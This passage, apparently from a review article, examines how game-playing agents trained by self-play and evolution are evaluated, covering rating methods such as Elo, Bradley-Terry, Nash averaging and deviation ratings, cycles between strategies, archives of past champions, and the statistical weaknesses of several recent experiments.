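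The third mechanism is deep evaluation, in which candidates first play three games against each opponent and the most promising ones then play 20. In preliminary tests, three-game scores had a rank correlation of 0.11 with scores from 20 to 40 games, so selecting candidates by three-game scores alone would have been close to random.

The reported *p*-value of 0.69 implies that this correlation came from only about 16 programs, so the true value could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.6. A low correlation is still plausible because three games against each of five opponents give a standard error of about 13 percentage points, which would hide most differences between programs of similar strength.

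FAMOU's progress scores may also partly reflect this luck. In one Gemini run, the best program's score rose from 0.54 to 0.77 between iterations 340 and 380. But the three Gemini runs averaged 0.505 on the final test, with a standard deviation of 0.108, so no run can have scored above about 0.66 on that test. Luck may not explain the whole difference, because the progress scores may have come from games against easier opponents as well as from fewer games.

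### Did the new opponents cause the improvement?

Besides using different opponents, the three systems choose parents and maintain their populations differently, so the main comparison cannot isolate the effect of adding champions. Li and colleagues therefore ran FAMOU with Gemini and removed FAMOU's mechanisms one at a time. They measured a combined score, weighted 70% on win rate and 30% on average winning margin.

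| Version of FAMOU | Combined score | Change | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.521 | | |
| Without adding champions | 0.450 | −0.071 | 0.084 |
| Without doubling weights | 0.424 | −0.097 | 0.160 |
| Without deep evaluation | 0.385 | −0.136 | 0.002 |
| Without any of the three | 0.432 | −0.089 | 0.020 |

Removing champion addition had the smallest effect. Removing deep evaluation did the most harm, even more than removing all three mechanisms together. One possible reason is that without deep evaluation, lucky programs become champions and join the opponents that later candidates train against.

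But Li and colleagues ran each version only once, and they call the results suggestive. The *p*-values compare two finished programs across ten opponents. The value of 0.002, for example, is the lowest the test can give with ten opponents, so the full system's program did better against all ten. This is good evidence that one program was better than the other, but not that deep evaluation was the cause, because another run of the same system could have produced a different program.

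The runs varied a lot. If the reduced versions vary as much as the full system, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.15, which is larger than any change in the table. FAMOU's scores also tended to jump suddenly, anywhere from iteration 80 to 370, so a run could look poor just because it ended before a jump.

Zeng and colleagues found that single runs can be unreliable. On their noisiest benchmark, one run per method identified the best of four methods only 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They did not test systems that evolve whole programs, which often have less noisy scores because the same program always gets the same result. That advantage is smaller in this game because it disables players at random.

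Without any of the three mechanisms, FAMOU scored 0.432, well above ShinkaEvolve's average of 0.319 and OpenEvolve's 0.257 with the same language model. It kept around 60% to 70% of its advantage over the other systems, even though the mechanisms were supposed to produce that advantage. This again depends on a single run, but it suggests that other parts of FAMOU mattered at least as much as these three mechanisms.

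The systems also used different amounts of computing. All had 400 iterations, but FAMOU played extra games for deep evaluation and against its champions. Its fast test takes 15 games against five opponents, and 45 after ten champions are added. The other systems had mostly stopped improving by iteration 240 to 280, so more iterations might not have helped them much, but more games per candidate might have.

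The experiment also lacks a comparison with a larger fixed set of opponents. Adding champions makes the set both larger and more up to date, and the larger size alone might explain the better results on unseen opponents. The tests of individual mechanisms don't show whether adding champions reduced overfitting, because the combined score mixes seen and unseen opponents.

### Results against other people's programs

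At least one of the unseen opponents resembled a training opponent in assigning roles by auction. Li and colleagues also had the best programs from all six combinations of system and language model play each other. FAMOU with DeepSeek had the highest average win rate, 69.8%. With DeepSeek, OpenEvolve's programs had a lower test score than ShinkaEvolve's but did better in direct games between the two. This fits the idea that much of ShinkaEvolve's score came from adapting to the training opponents.

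The best outside evidence comes from the Third International Maritime Capture the Flag Competition at the AAMAS 2026 conference. According to AAMAS's *Competitions*, entrants submitted Python code for a team of three. FAMOU's program placed first in the hardware round robin and third in simulation. Under the format in MCTF's *game rules scoring*, teams first play set opponents, one of them hidden, and the best teams then play each other. If the 2026 competition worked similarly, FAMOU's program did well against opponents written by people who had no connection to its training.

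These placings are evidence that the program was strong in general, but Li and colleagues don't report how many teams entered or how strong they were. The competition also didn't include programs from the other two systems or from FAMOU without champion addition. ShinkaEvolve's results on unseen opponents suggest that a program from that system might have placed much lower.

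## Can the two measures rank the same agents in opposite orders?

In Ananda Kumar's Exploding Kittens league, the agents that did best against outside opponents finished near the bottom when the trained agents played each other. The study covers ten training runs and 1.33 million evaluation games, in enough detail to check how far the two rankings differ.

### Five recipes for a card player

In the two-player game, each player starts with eight cards and draws from a pile of 35 that contains one Exploding Kitten. A player who draws it loses unless they hold a Defuse card. Neither player sees the other's hand.

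Ananda Kumar first trained five agents with different learning algorithms against a player that moves at random. In four of the five training recipes, a new network learned to copy a set of such agents, called teachers. It then played 1.25 million league games against both fixed opponents and saved copies of itself, with a new copy added every 10,000 games.

| Recipe | Teachers | Fixed opponents in the league |
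|---|---|---|
| A | Five algorithms and a rule-based bot | 30, including the bot and the random player |
| A-plus | Same as A | Same as A, but played more often |
| B-grpo | Six stages of one GRPO agent | 26 GRPO agents |
| B-ppo | Six stages of one PPO agent | 26 PPO agents |
| D | None | The random player |

GRPO is a relative of PPO that compares each game's result with the average result against the same opponent. Each recipe had two league runs, one using GRPO and one using PPO.

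A-plus differs from A in one setting. The league normally chose opponents by prioritized self-play, but in A-plus it restricted the choice to fixed opponents 40% of the time. By the end of training, fixed opponents made up 58% to 60% of A-plus's games, compared with about 30% for the B recipes and 3% for D. Ananda Kumar did not record the share for A.

The ten best saved agents from each recipe played a 50-agent round robin, with 500 games per pair. The top 20 then played a final with 2,000 games per pair. Each finalist also played 1,000 games against the random player, 1,000 against the rule-based bot and 200 against each of two language models, Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-31B. The models received the same information as the agents, as text. Agents alternated seats throughout, because the first player won 63% of games in the round robin.

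### Best against outsiders, near the bottom among themselves

These are the average results of the finalists from each recipe.

| Recipe | Finalists | Win rate vs language models | vs random player | vs rule-based bot | Average place in the final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-plus | 3 | 92.7% | 93.9% | 97.3% | 17.7 |
| B-grpo | 9 | 88.4% | 89.6% | 93.2% | 5.4 |
| D | 2 | 87.6% | 90.2% | 94.8% | 10.0 |
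| B-ppo | 1 | 87.0% | 85.9% | 91.0% | 18.0 |
| A | 5 | 85.2% | 89.7% | 95.4% | 14.0 |

A-plus came first against every outside opponent, yet its three finalists placed 16th, 17th and 20th in the final. A-plus trained against the random player and the bot, so its results against them partly reflect that practice. The language models were held out of training, so its 92.7% against them is more informative. That is 7.5 points above A's result, or about seven standard errors, so luck in the test games cannot explain the gap.

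Luck in training could still explain the result, because each recipe was trained with only one random seed. All 20 finalists came from the runs updated with GRPO. The three A-plus agents are therefore snapshots of one run, the nine B-grpo agents are snapshots of another, and the whole table compares five runs.

Across the 20 finalists, rank in the final was almost unrelated to rank against the language models. The correlation was −0.12, and the standard error would be about 0.23 even if the 20 agents were independent. Without the three A-plus agents, the correlation is +0.33, so the negative sign comes from that one unusual run, and the two measures did not generally rank the agents in opposite orders. The champion of the final also won 92.2% of its games against the language models, which is not statistically different from A-plus's win rate.

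The reversal was clearer against the rule-based bot. In Ananda Kumar's results, the correlation between rank in the final and rank against the bot is −0.52. The champion came 18th against the bot, and the agent that finished last in the final came second. But the six best scores against the bot all belong to agents from A and A-plus, the only recipes that included training against it.

Ananda Kumar suggests that A-plus learned to handle unfamiliar styles by playing varied fixed opponents, while the other agents learned to beat strong players resembling themselves. A-plus may instead have had more practice at punishing weak play. Most of its fixed opponents had trained only against the random player, and the outside opponents were weak too. Qwen won exactly half its games against the random player, and Gemma won 66%. The rule-based bot did worse than the random player against both language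 models and all 20 finalists. A strong outside opponent would help distinguish the two explanations, but the study did not include one.

### Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings

Researchers usually summarize a tournament with a rating for each agent. Both common systems use the logistic curve introduced earlier, in which a lead of 200 points means an expected score of 76%. Elo updates the ratings after each game:

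$$r_i \leftarrow r_i + K\,(S - \hat p)$$

*S* is the result, *p̂* is the expected score, and *K* is often 16 or 32. With *K* = 32, a 200-point favorite gains about 8 points for a win and loses about 24 for a defeat. Recent games count most, which suits players whose strength changes, but the final ratings depend on the order of the games.

A Bradley-Terry rating uses the same curve but fits all the games at once, choosing the ratings that make the observed results most likely. Balduzzi and colleagues show that at the best fit, each agent's predicted total score equals its actual total. In a round robin where every pair plays the same number of games, the ratings therefore rank agents in the same order as their average win rates. They express in-population fitness on a different scale.

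The fit also reproduces only the totals, not the results of individual pairings. In the three-way circle of Go programs described earlier, the value version of AlphaGo beats the policy version in 70% of games, but Elo ratings fitted to a group of eight programs predict that the policy version wins 59%.

Balduzzi and colleagues correct this by giving each player two more numbers, *u* and *v*, that describe style. The predicted log-odds of *i* beating *j*, in suitable units, become

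$$r_i - r_j + u_i v_j - v_i u_j$$

The last two terms change sign when the players swap places, so they can represent a cycle of wins. With them, the model predicts the right favorite in all three pairings and gives the value version a 72% chance of beating the policy version. The better fit is expected, since the larger model uses up to 24 numbers to fit only 28 pairings among eight programs. The larger model also no longer gives a single ranking, because which program is better depends on the opponent.

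### Winning games or beating opponents

Ananda Kumar ranked the agents by Bradley-Terry rating and also by match record, where all the games between two agents count as one match. By match record, winning 52% of the games against an opponent counts as much as winning 70%.

Ranking by games won and ranking by matches won put different agents first in the 50-agent round robin. The last agent saved from recipe A's run won the most games, 58.5%, but came eighth by matches, with 38 wins and 11 losses. It won 76% of its games against its easiest opponent and 37% against its hardest. The eventual champion, from B-grpo, won 57.0% of its games and 47 of its 49 matches, and scored between 49% and 70% against each opponent.

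The difference grew in the final, which no longer included the weaker agents. Recipe A's agent still came second by games, with 53.9%, but it lost 11 of its 19 matches and came ninth by match record. It averaged 64.6% of the games in its eight wins and 46.1% in its losses. An experimenter would choose this agent to beat weak players by large margins, but would choose the champion if rarely losing a match mattered more.

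When agents beat each other in a circle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), no ranking can agree with every result. Among the top 20 agents in the round robin, 15% of all possible trios formed such a circle in their 500-game matches. If every match were a coin toss, we would expect 25%.

Some of these circles were noise, since the same agents formed far fewer in the final, where each pair played 2,000 games instead of 500. In a trio that does not form a circle, exactly one agent beats the other two, so an agent with *w* match wins is the best member of *w*(*w* − 1)/2 such trios. Adding this up over the 20 agents' match records in the final gives 1,035 of the 1,140 trios. The other 105, or 9%, are circles.

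But noise does not explain every win by a lower-rated agent. In 26 of the 190 pairings among the top 20 agents in the round robin, the lower-rated agent won by enough that the 95% interval excluded an even match. If the higher-rated agent were always at least as good, luck would produce fewer than five such results on average.

### What a second Scissors does

Nine of the 20 finalists came from one run, B-grpo, so both rankings depended heavily on how an agent did against that run. An agent that lost narrowly to one B-grpo snapshot would probably lose to several others, and each loss would count as a separate match.

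Rock-paper-scissors gives a simple example of the effect of duplicates. One agent always plays Rock, one always plays Paper and one always plays Scissors, and each plays against the other two. Then a second Scissors agent joins.

| Agent | Average with one Scissors | Average with two |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 50% | 67% |
| Paper | 50% | 33% |
| Scissors | 50% | 50% |

Rock now always beats two opponents and loses to one, while Paper always beats one and loses to two. None of the agents has learned anything, but selection by average win rate would favor Rock and remove Paper. A Bradley-Terry fit to the four-agent results puts Rock about 183 points above Paper, which predicts that Rock wins 74% of its games against Paper, although Paper always beats Rock.

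Copies can distort ratings outside games too. Developers of language models fit Bradley-Terry scores to people's choices between answers. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that a standard form of this fit can change noticeably when someone adds an exact copy of one answer.

### Nash averaging

*Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (2022) points out that a plain average treats every opponent in the table as equally likely to appear. Adding a copy of an opponent therefore doubles the weight of that style of play. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed using a second game to choose the weights.

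In this second game, two people each secretly choose an agent to play for them, and they may choose at random with any probabilities they like. The aim is to find a mix of agents that no other choice beats on average. Writing *p*ⱼ for agent *j*'s share of the mix and *m* for the win-rate table, the condition is

$$\sum_j p_j\, m(a_i, a_j) \le \tfrac12 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

This mix is a Nash equilibrium of the second game, and the left-hand side is agent *i*'s Nash average. Balduzzi and colleagues use log-odds, but the examples below use win rates because log-odds are infinite for an agent that always wins.

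With one agent of each kind, the mix gives Rock, Paper and Scissors a third each. A larger share for Scissors would let an opponent profit by choosing Rock. When the second Scissors joins, the two copies have to share that third between them. Rock's Nash average is then

$$\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac13\cdot 0 + \tfrac16\cdot 1 + \tfrac16\cdot 1 = \tfrac12$$

and the other agents also get a half, exactly as before. The copies could divide their third in any proportion, so Balduzzi and colleagues pick the most even mix (the one with the greatest entropy), which gives each a sixth.

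For the three Go programs, the Nash equilibrium mix is 62.5% the value version, 25% Zen and 12.5% the policy version. All three tie on Nash average, although the policy version has the highest plain average.

In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) used Nash averaging to choose test opponents for simulated soccer, where they had no human players or handwritten bots to use. They had ten trained teams play a million matches, and the Nash equilibrium gave weight to only three of them. Among these three, team A won or drew 59.7% of its matches against B, B won or drew 71.1% against C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A. They then used the three teams as a fixed panel for testing new agents.

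### What Nash averaging leaves out

If one agent beats every other, the mix consists only of that agent. This happened in the Exploding Kittens final, where the champion won all 19 matches. Each agent's Nash average there is its win rate against the champion, and results among the other 19 agents don't affect it. Adding the language models, the bot and the random player to the table would not change these averages, because the champion beats them too. A-plus's advantage against outsiders would therefore not affect its Nash average. This makes Nash averaging suitable for someone who expects opponents to choose the strongest agent available, but not for someone whose agent will meet mostly weak players.

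Balduzzi and colleagues also warn that a tiny change in the results can change the mix abruptly. In their example with three agents, the mix is half the first agent and half the third when those two are almost exactly even. The second agent loses to the first and beats the third by the same margin, so it scores 50% on average. If the first agent gains the slightest edge over the third, which could happen through a few lucky games, it makes up the whole mix, and the second agent's score falls to the equivalent of an 18% win rate.

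Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, study this sensitivity for language models rated by people who each see only a few of them. They make the equilibrium unique by adding a penalty to the second game, and they prove that the mix then changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the table. A stronger penalty makes this multiple smaller. But a common penalty, the sum of the squared shares, pulls the mix toward equal weights for all agents, which brings back the plain average and its sensitivity to duplicates.

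The mix also depends on which agents are in the table. A strategy that none of them uses has no weight, even if it would easily beat them all.

### Newer ratings that ignore duplicates

Balduzzi and colleagues' method applies only to two-player zero-sum games. In other games, different equilibria can give different ratings, and finding an equilibrium can take far too long. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by using a looser kind of equilibrium, in which a mediator may coordinate the players' choices.

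An agent's deviation rating is the average amount a player would gain, or more often lose, by switching to that agent instead of following the mediator. The algorithm first finds the coordinated plan that makes the largest such gain as small as possible. It fixes the ratings of the agents that reach this limit, then repeats the calculation for the rest. Each step is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently, and there are no more steps than agents to rate. Filling in the table of results takes the most work, because three players with 100 choices each already produce a million combinations.

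This method gives the same ratings as Nash averaging in two-player zero-sum games, apart from a constant, so it also produces ties. When Marris and colleagues rated language models on 18 tasks, four models tied for first place because each was better than the others at something.

They also tried the ratings as fitness scores. Starting with eight random strategies per player, they repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones and measured how close the survivors came to an equilibrium of the full game. Plain averages and deviation ratings both led to progress in a zero-sum game, but only deviation ratings did in a game that was not zero-sum. The experiment covers only one small game of each kind, but gives little reason to replace plain averages when selecting agents for ordinary two-player games.

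Duplicate tests can also steer development. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, simulated developers who kept adding whichever model got the highest rating on a set of prompts. The models increasingly specialized in the skills tested by the most prompts when rated by Elo, while they kept a broader range of skills under an equilibrium rating.

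A guarantee about exact copies is of limited use when agents are only similar, as snapshots from one training run are. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) found no exact duplicates among the candidates in Scottish election data, although candidates of the same party were often near-duplicates. Liu, Gemp and colleagues therefore choose among equilibria using a measure of variety that accounts for similarity between strategies. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a simpler remedy, which keeps the Bradley-Terry model but weights the data so that near-duplicates do not shift the scores. This requires a measure of how similar two agents are, and for game players someone has to decide which differences in play matter.

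### Backgammon's disappearing circles

These corrections matter less in games where a better player does better against nearly everyone. Backgammon seems to be one. Pollack and Blair reported cycles in who beat whom among the later champions of their self-play run, but each match had few games.

Çakman (2008), in *Analysing and Exploiting Transitivity to Coevolve Neural Network Backgammon Players*, evolved backgammon networks by having them play each other, and saved the best one at regular intervals. In a tournament between these champions with 30 games per match, there appeared to be many cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Increasing the number of games to 200 cut the standard error from about 9 percentage points to 3.5. Most of the disorder among the early champions then disappeared, and later champions almost always beat earlier ones.

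The two measures agreed in this run. Champions improved fastest against Pubeval, the fixed test program, during the period when they most consistently beat their predecessors. Later, their scores against Pubeval leveled off, and results between champions became mixed.

That mixture could have come from circles or from champions that were about equally good. Çakman had each champion play the previous two again, with 10,000 games per match. The results settled near 50%, and a search through them found no circles, even with margins of one or two points. This is good evidence against circles among neighboring champions of one run, but it does not rule out circles between networks from separate runs, which may differ more in style.

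### How common are circles in real games?

Most complicated games contain circles if every conceivable player counts. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a circle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In their proof, players use their early moves to signal an identity number. Both players then look up who is supposed to win, and the designated loser deliberately loses. Nobody would train such an agent on purpose, so the practical question is how often ordinary agents form circles.

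To estimate this, they created about 1,000 agents for each of several games, mostly by varying how far a search program looks ahead and its random seed. They also included agents that tried to lose. For each game, they found the equilibrium mix, set aside the agents in it as one group, and did the same with the rest until none remained. Agents in a large group counter one another, so no single one dominates. The groups were largest at medium strength and smaller among the weakest and strongest agents, which gives the spinning-top shape.

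Under this account, the two measures should agree about agents whose strengths are far apart, and agree better among very strong agents than among average ones. The evidence somewhat favors this idea, because changing how far a program looks ahead directly makes it stronger or weaker, whereas agents from a single training run may be much closer in strength. The shape also doesn't hold in every game. In Blotto, a game from economics in which players secretly divide their forces among several battlefields, the groups kept growing as the players got stronger.

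In Exploding Kittens, the trained agents were close enough in strength that a difference in style could change which of two agents won more games. In the 50-agent round robin, the champion won at most 70% of its games against any other agent, a lead of about 147 rating points. A difference in style worth slightly more than that would reverse even its most one-sided pairing. The finalists were much further ahead of the outsiders. Each won at least 82% of its games against the two language models combined, 85% against the random player and 91% against the bot, so both measures rank the finalists above all four.

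## Does keeping old champions as opponents give lasting progress?

An archive of old champions combines features of a fixed opponent and a changing population. The archived agents never change, so a learner that forgets how to beat them loses points. They come from the experiment, so nobody has to supply a good player, and new ones are added as the population improves. Training Hernandez and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors network against its whole history kept it from cycling. But an agent can keep beating its own ancestors, which Miconi calls historical progress, without getting better against other opponents.

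### The hall of fame and two ways of keeping variety

Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew introduced the best-known archive, the hall of fame, in the 1990s. After each generation, the program stores a copy of the best agent. Later agents play some current opponents and a sample of the stored ones. When Lubberts and Miikkulainen used a hall of fame for their Go networks, they drew the sample at random because Rosin had found that choosing it more carefully worked no better.

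Rosin and Belew combined the archive with competitive fitness sharing. Under this rule, which the Go experiment used, all the agents that beat an opponent split the point for that win equally.

| Agent | Opponents it beats | Wins | Shared fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | ½ + ½ + ½ = 1.5 |
| Q | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | ½ + ½ + ½ = 1.5 |
| R | 4, 5 | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Selection by wins would remove R, the only agent that can beat opponents 4 and 5, whereas selection by shared fitness ranks R first. R keeps this advantage only while its rivals resemble each other. If Q died out, P would score 3 and overtake R.

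Fitness sharing also magnifies the effect of luck. If each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of beating a strong opponent, one of them will typically win, and that lucky win counts as much as two of P's wins.

Rosin and Belew's third technique, shared sampling, picks varied opponents when there is no time to play them all. Suppose P, Q and R are now possible opponents for another population, which can play only two of them. The program first picks an agent with the most wins, say P, and then R, which does well where P does badly. Adding Q would only repeat the test that P provides.

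The hall of fame mattered least of the three techniques in Go, but the networks that used all three needed only 7 generations to beat GNU Go. A run that short gives agents little time to forget anything, so it is a poor test of the hall of fame's main purpose, which is to prevent forgetting.

### When the archive outweighs the present

If a program samples evenly from all past champions, it picks recent ones less often as the run goes on. The last ten generations make up a tenth of the archive at generation 100 but only a hundredth at generation 1,000. By then, an agent that plays ten archived opponents has a 90% chance of meeting none from those last ten generations.

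Selection against old champions increasingly fits agents to the history of one run, which Miconi and Channon call ossification in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*. They discuss an experiment with predator and prey robots in which a hall of fame of past champions made robots better at beating their own ancestors. But robots that had evolved against only the last ten generations' champions tended to do better when the two groups met.

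The hall of fame had the advantage in a simpler version of that experiment, in which the prey had no camera and could sense a predator only at close range. The populations in that version cycled between a few strategies, and the hall of fame reduced the cycling. When the prey had a camera, the populations improved for longer without a hall of fame, so there was less forgetting to prevent, but games against old champions still replaced games against current ones. That would explain the reversal, although results varied widely between runs in both versions.

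### Pruning the archive

An experimenter can also cap the archive's size and remove redundant and dominated agents, as the MaxSolve algorithm does (de Jong, 2005). In the example above, Q is redundant because it beats the same opponents as P. An agent that beat only opponents 1 and 2 would be dominated, because P beats both and one more.

De Jong designed MaxSolve to guarantee that its solutions never get worse when the goal is the highest average score against all opponents. This guarantee depends on reliable game results. If games involve luck, a weak agent can win enough to enter the archive, and a strong one can appear dominated by another agent.

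Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, describe a stricter variant that Samothrakis, Lucas and Runarsson used for the board game Othello in 2013. A new agent entered the archive only if it beat every member, and it replaced the oldest member. Training this way produced much stronger players than training against randomly generated opponents. Its inventors noted that the method works only if games between the same two players always have the same result.

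This rule can also stall when strategies beat each other in a circle, as in Rock Paper Scissors. Once the archive contains a player that always chooses Rock, one that always chooses Paper and one that always chooses Scissors, no newcomer that sticks to one move can beat all three, so the archive never changes again.

### Discarding changes that help only against recent opponents

Simione and Nolfi's own method, which Nolfi later called Generalist, has no archive. It keeps 80 predators and 80 prey, and the two sides take turns evolving. In each phase, ten agents from one side evolve for 100 generations against ten opponents from the other. A mutated copy replaces its parent if it does at least as well against those ten.

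At the end of the phase, the ten evolved agents play all 80 opponents. The program ranks them together with the 80 original agents and keeps the best 80. Suppose an evolved agent has gained 10 points against its ten training opponents but lost 3 points against each of the other 70. Its average has changed by

$$\frac{10 \times 10 - 70 \times 3}{80} \approx -1.4$$

points, so a change that looked like an improvement during the phase counts against it in the ranking. Simione and Nolfi compare this to testing a machine-learning model on validation data, which it did not train on.

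To pass the filter, an evolved agent has to outrank the weakest members of the population, not its own parent, so a slightly worse copy of a strong agent can still pass. The other 70 opponents are not held out, because results against them affect which agents survive. They expose a lost skill only if some of them still play in a way that exploits its absence.

Simione and Nolfi ran the method five times for 150,000 generations. They also ran a version without the filter, in which all 80 agents evolved against all 80 opponents. The unfiltered version showed almost no statistically significant progress against either earlier or later opponents. With the filter, final predators scored about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000 and 0.25 against current prey, where a higher score means a faster capture. Final prey also did better against old predators than against current ones.

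The predators became better hunters during the filtered run, but their average score against current prey fell because the prey improved faster.

The number of agents evolving at once also rose from 10 to 80 between the two versions, so the filter is not the only difference. But the unfiltered agents made no measurable progress even though they trained against eight times as many opponents at a time.

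### Four methods with the same budget

Nolfi and Pagliuca compared Generalist with three kinds of archive, running each method ten times for 75 billion simulated steps per run. Predator robots chased slightly faster prey robots in a walled arena three meters square. A predator scored close to 1 for an immediate capture and 0 if the prey survived for 1,000 steps, and the prey's score was 1 minus the predator's.

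The plain archive stored the best agent of every generation, and agents played ten opponents drawn at random from it. The pruned archive was a version of MaxSolve. Nolfi and Pagliuca adapted it because the original rule for dominated agents assumes that results do not form cycles. They divided the run into ten phases and called an agent dominated if another did at least as well, on average, against the opponents of every phase. They tried several size limits and got the best results with large archives of up to 25,000 agents. The shared archive held champions from ten separate populations, which all drew opponents from it.

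At the end, the best predator and the best prey from each run entered a tournament in which every predator chased every prey.

| Method | Agents that supply opponents | Average predator score | Average prey score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain archive | All champions of one population | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Pruned archive | Up to 25,000 champions of one population | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Shared archive | All champions of ten populations | 0.415 | 0.613 |
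| Generalist | 80 current agents | 0.572 | 0.720 |

The methods ranked in the same order for both species. Generalist did statistically significantly better than each archive, as did the shared archive compared with the plain one. Pruning did not significantly improve on the plain archive.

This is better evidence of general strength than a tournament among ancestors, because 39 of each robot's 40 opponents came from other runs. But those opponents still had the same bodies and the same kind of neural network, and competed in the same arena. The statistical tests may also overstate certainty if they treated every pairing as independent, since each robot appears in many pairings and there were only ten runs per method.

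The shared archive's result shows the value of variety. Ten populations use about ten times as many steps per generation as one, so each had time for only about a tenth as many generations. Their champions were still better than those of a single population.

Variety may also explain part of Generalist's success. Generalist maintained 80 lineages, compared with ten for the shared archive and one for each of the other two methods. A shared archive fed by 80 populations would have been a useful comparison. Simione and Nolfi's results with an unfiltered population suggest that 80 lineages are not enough without the filter, but that experiment used a simpler evolutionary algorithm.

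The filter's extra games made up less than a tenth of the total, going by the published pseudocode. Every 20 generations, the 80 agents on each side played each other, and the evolved agents then played all 80 opponents.

Generalist was also the only method whose final robots did steadily better the older their opponents were, all the way back to the start. With the plain and pruned archives, this pattern held for only the last four of the ten phases, even though those robots had trained against old opponents throughout. Training against an archive rewards a good average result over the whole history, and an agent can raise that average while getting worse against opponents from some phases.

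Suppose the archive contains 500 champions, and an agent wins 60% of its games against one of them. A mutation makes it lose every game against that champion but raises its win rate against each of the other 499 by one percentage point. Its average win rate rises by (499 × 1 − 60)/500, or about 0.9 points, so selection favors the mutation even though the agent can no longer beat that champion. Weighting hard opponents more heavily, as AlphaStar's league did, increases the penalty for such a loss.

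### Programs that fight all their predecessors

*Digital Red Queen* uses an archive of past winners to evolve programs that a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes and alters. The programs, called warriors, compete in the game Core War, where they share a computer memory of 8,000 cells and try to crash one another by overwriting each other's instructions. In each round, the algorithm evolves one new warrior to do well against the winners of all previous rounds, then adds it to the opponents for the next round.

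*Digital Red Queen* first tests evolution against fixed opponents. The researchers evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written warriors, with 1,000 iterations per run. Of the human-written warriors, 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior, but a single evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% of them on average.

The developers then ran the full algorithm starting from each of 96 human warriors. They tested the winner of each round in one-on-one battles against 317 human warriors. The algorithm had not trained against any of these, except possibly the one that started the run. The average share that a winner beat or tied, which the developers call generality, rose over the rounds. One warrior beat 254 of the 317 and tied with another 14, or 84.5% combined, though the developers chose it to show how well the method can do.

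The improvement may come partly from longer search. Each round began with all earlier winners as possible parents, so a warrior from round ten built on ten searches, whereas each warrior in the fixed-opponent experiment came from one search. To separate the effect of new opponents from the effect of extra search, the developers would have had to continue the fixed-opponent runs for as many iterations.

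The experiment varied how many previous winners each new warrior had to face. Warriors became more general at every setting, even when they faced only the winner of the previous round. A changing opponent was therefore enough to produce more general warriors here, even without keeping many old winners as opponents. However, the runs with fewer past opponents still kept their old winners as parents.

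Raising the number of remembered winners from one to ten cut the number of circles by 77%. Some of the circles may have been noise, like those among Çakman's backgammon champions. Each result was an average over 20 battles with random starting positions, so evenly matched warriors could form circles by chance.

The scoring differs from that of most archives because the new warrior fights all its predecessors at once. A battle with *N* warriors distributes *N* points evenly over its duration, and the warriors still alive at each moment split that moment's points equally. If everyone survives to the end, each scores 1, while a warrior that crashed all the others immediately would score almost *N*. A warrior can therefore do well by outlasting opponents that destroy each other. This strategy does not help in the one-on-one tests against human warriors, which makes the rise in generality more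 convincing.

### Different runs, similar behavior

Warriors from separate runs also came to behave more alike. The developers listed each warrior's scores against all 317 human warriors, and these lists varied less between runs as the rounds went on. The warriors' source code did not become more similar, at least as measured by a language model's numerical summary of the text. The developers compare this similar behavior from different code to the separate evolution of eyes in insects and mammals.

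It would be encouraging if every run discovered the same good general strategy, because that would suggest that the result does not depend much on where a run starts. But rising generality alone would produce some convergence, since warriors that beat nearly all the same opponents must have similar lists of scores. The convergence was also weak. It did not appear in every run, and the fitted curve implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

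Behavior within each run also changed more slowly over time, partly because of the method. The newest opponent is one of two in the second round but one of twenty by the twentieth, so adding it then hardly changes what selection rewards. A run's behavior can therefore stabilize because its archive has grown, even if better strategies remain to be found.

### Recent opponents or a wider range

Ding (2026) tested a similar question in *ShuttleArena*, using reinforcement learning agents that play simulated badminton rallies. For the first 3 million training steps, the agent played mainly against its most recent saved copies. Ding then compared two ways of continuing, using five random seeds. One still used mainly recent copies. The other drew 70% of opponents from the agent's longer history, still favoring newer copies, 20% from recent copies and 10% from simple rule-based players.

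The agents' ratings leveled off at around 3 million steps with recent opponents, but kept rising until 5 or 6 million with the wider range. Ding concludes that broader sampling delays the point at which self-play stops improving the agent.

The new mixture also doubled the share of rule-based players, from 5% to 10%, which might account for some of the gain. Singh's experiment with a random player suggests that even a small share of games against an outside player can affect what a self-play agent learns. A run with the wider history and the original 5% of rule-based players would show how much the old copies contributed.

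Ding calculated the ratings from games among saved agents, which favors the agent that practiced against a wide range of them. The later agents beat many earlier ones, so the experiment supports historical progress. A match against agents from independent runs that used neither schedule would show whether practicing against a wider range also helped against unfamiliar styles.

### What an archive costs

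Playing every archived champion soon takes a lot of computation. If a population of 100 agents evolves for 500 generations and each agent plays every past champion once, the run needs about 12.5 million games. Sampling ten champions per agent reduces this to 500,000. But if only one of 500 champions can expose a particular weakness, a sample of ten includes it 2% of the time.

Many games against early champions also provide little information, because the learner soon beats them easily. Prioritized self-play avoids most of these games, but it needs an up-to-date estimate of the learner's win rate against every archived agent.

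Old champions can also bias selection when many of them are similar. Miconi and Channon point out that when evolution stabilizes, champions from neighboring generations tend to resemble each other. If the champions from 300 of 500 generations share one style, that style makes up 60% of the archive. Selection then favors agents that beat it, just as adding a second Scissors player favored Rock. The style's weight depends on how long it lasted, which may have little to do with how strong it is or how often future opponents will use it.

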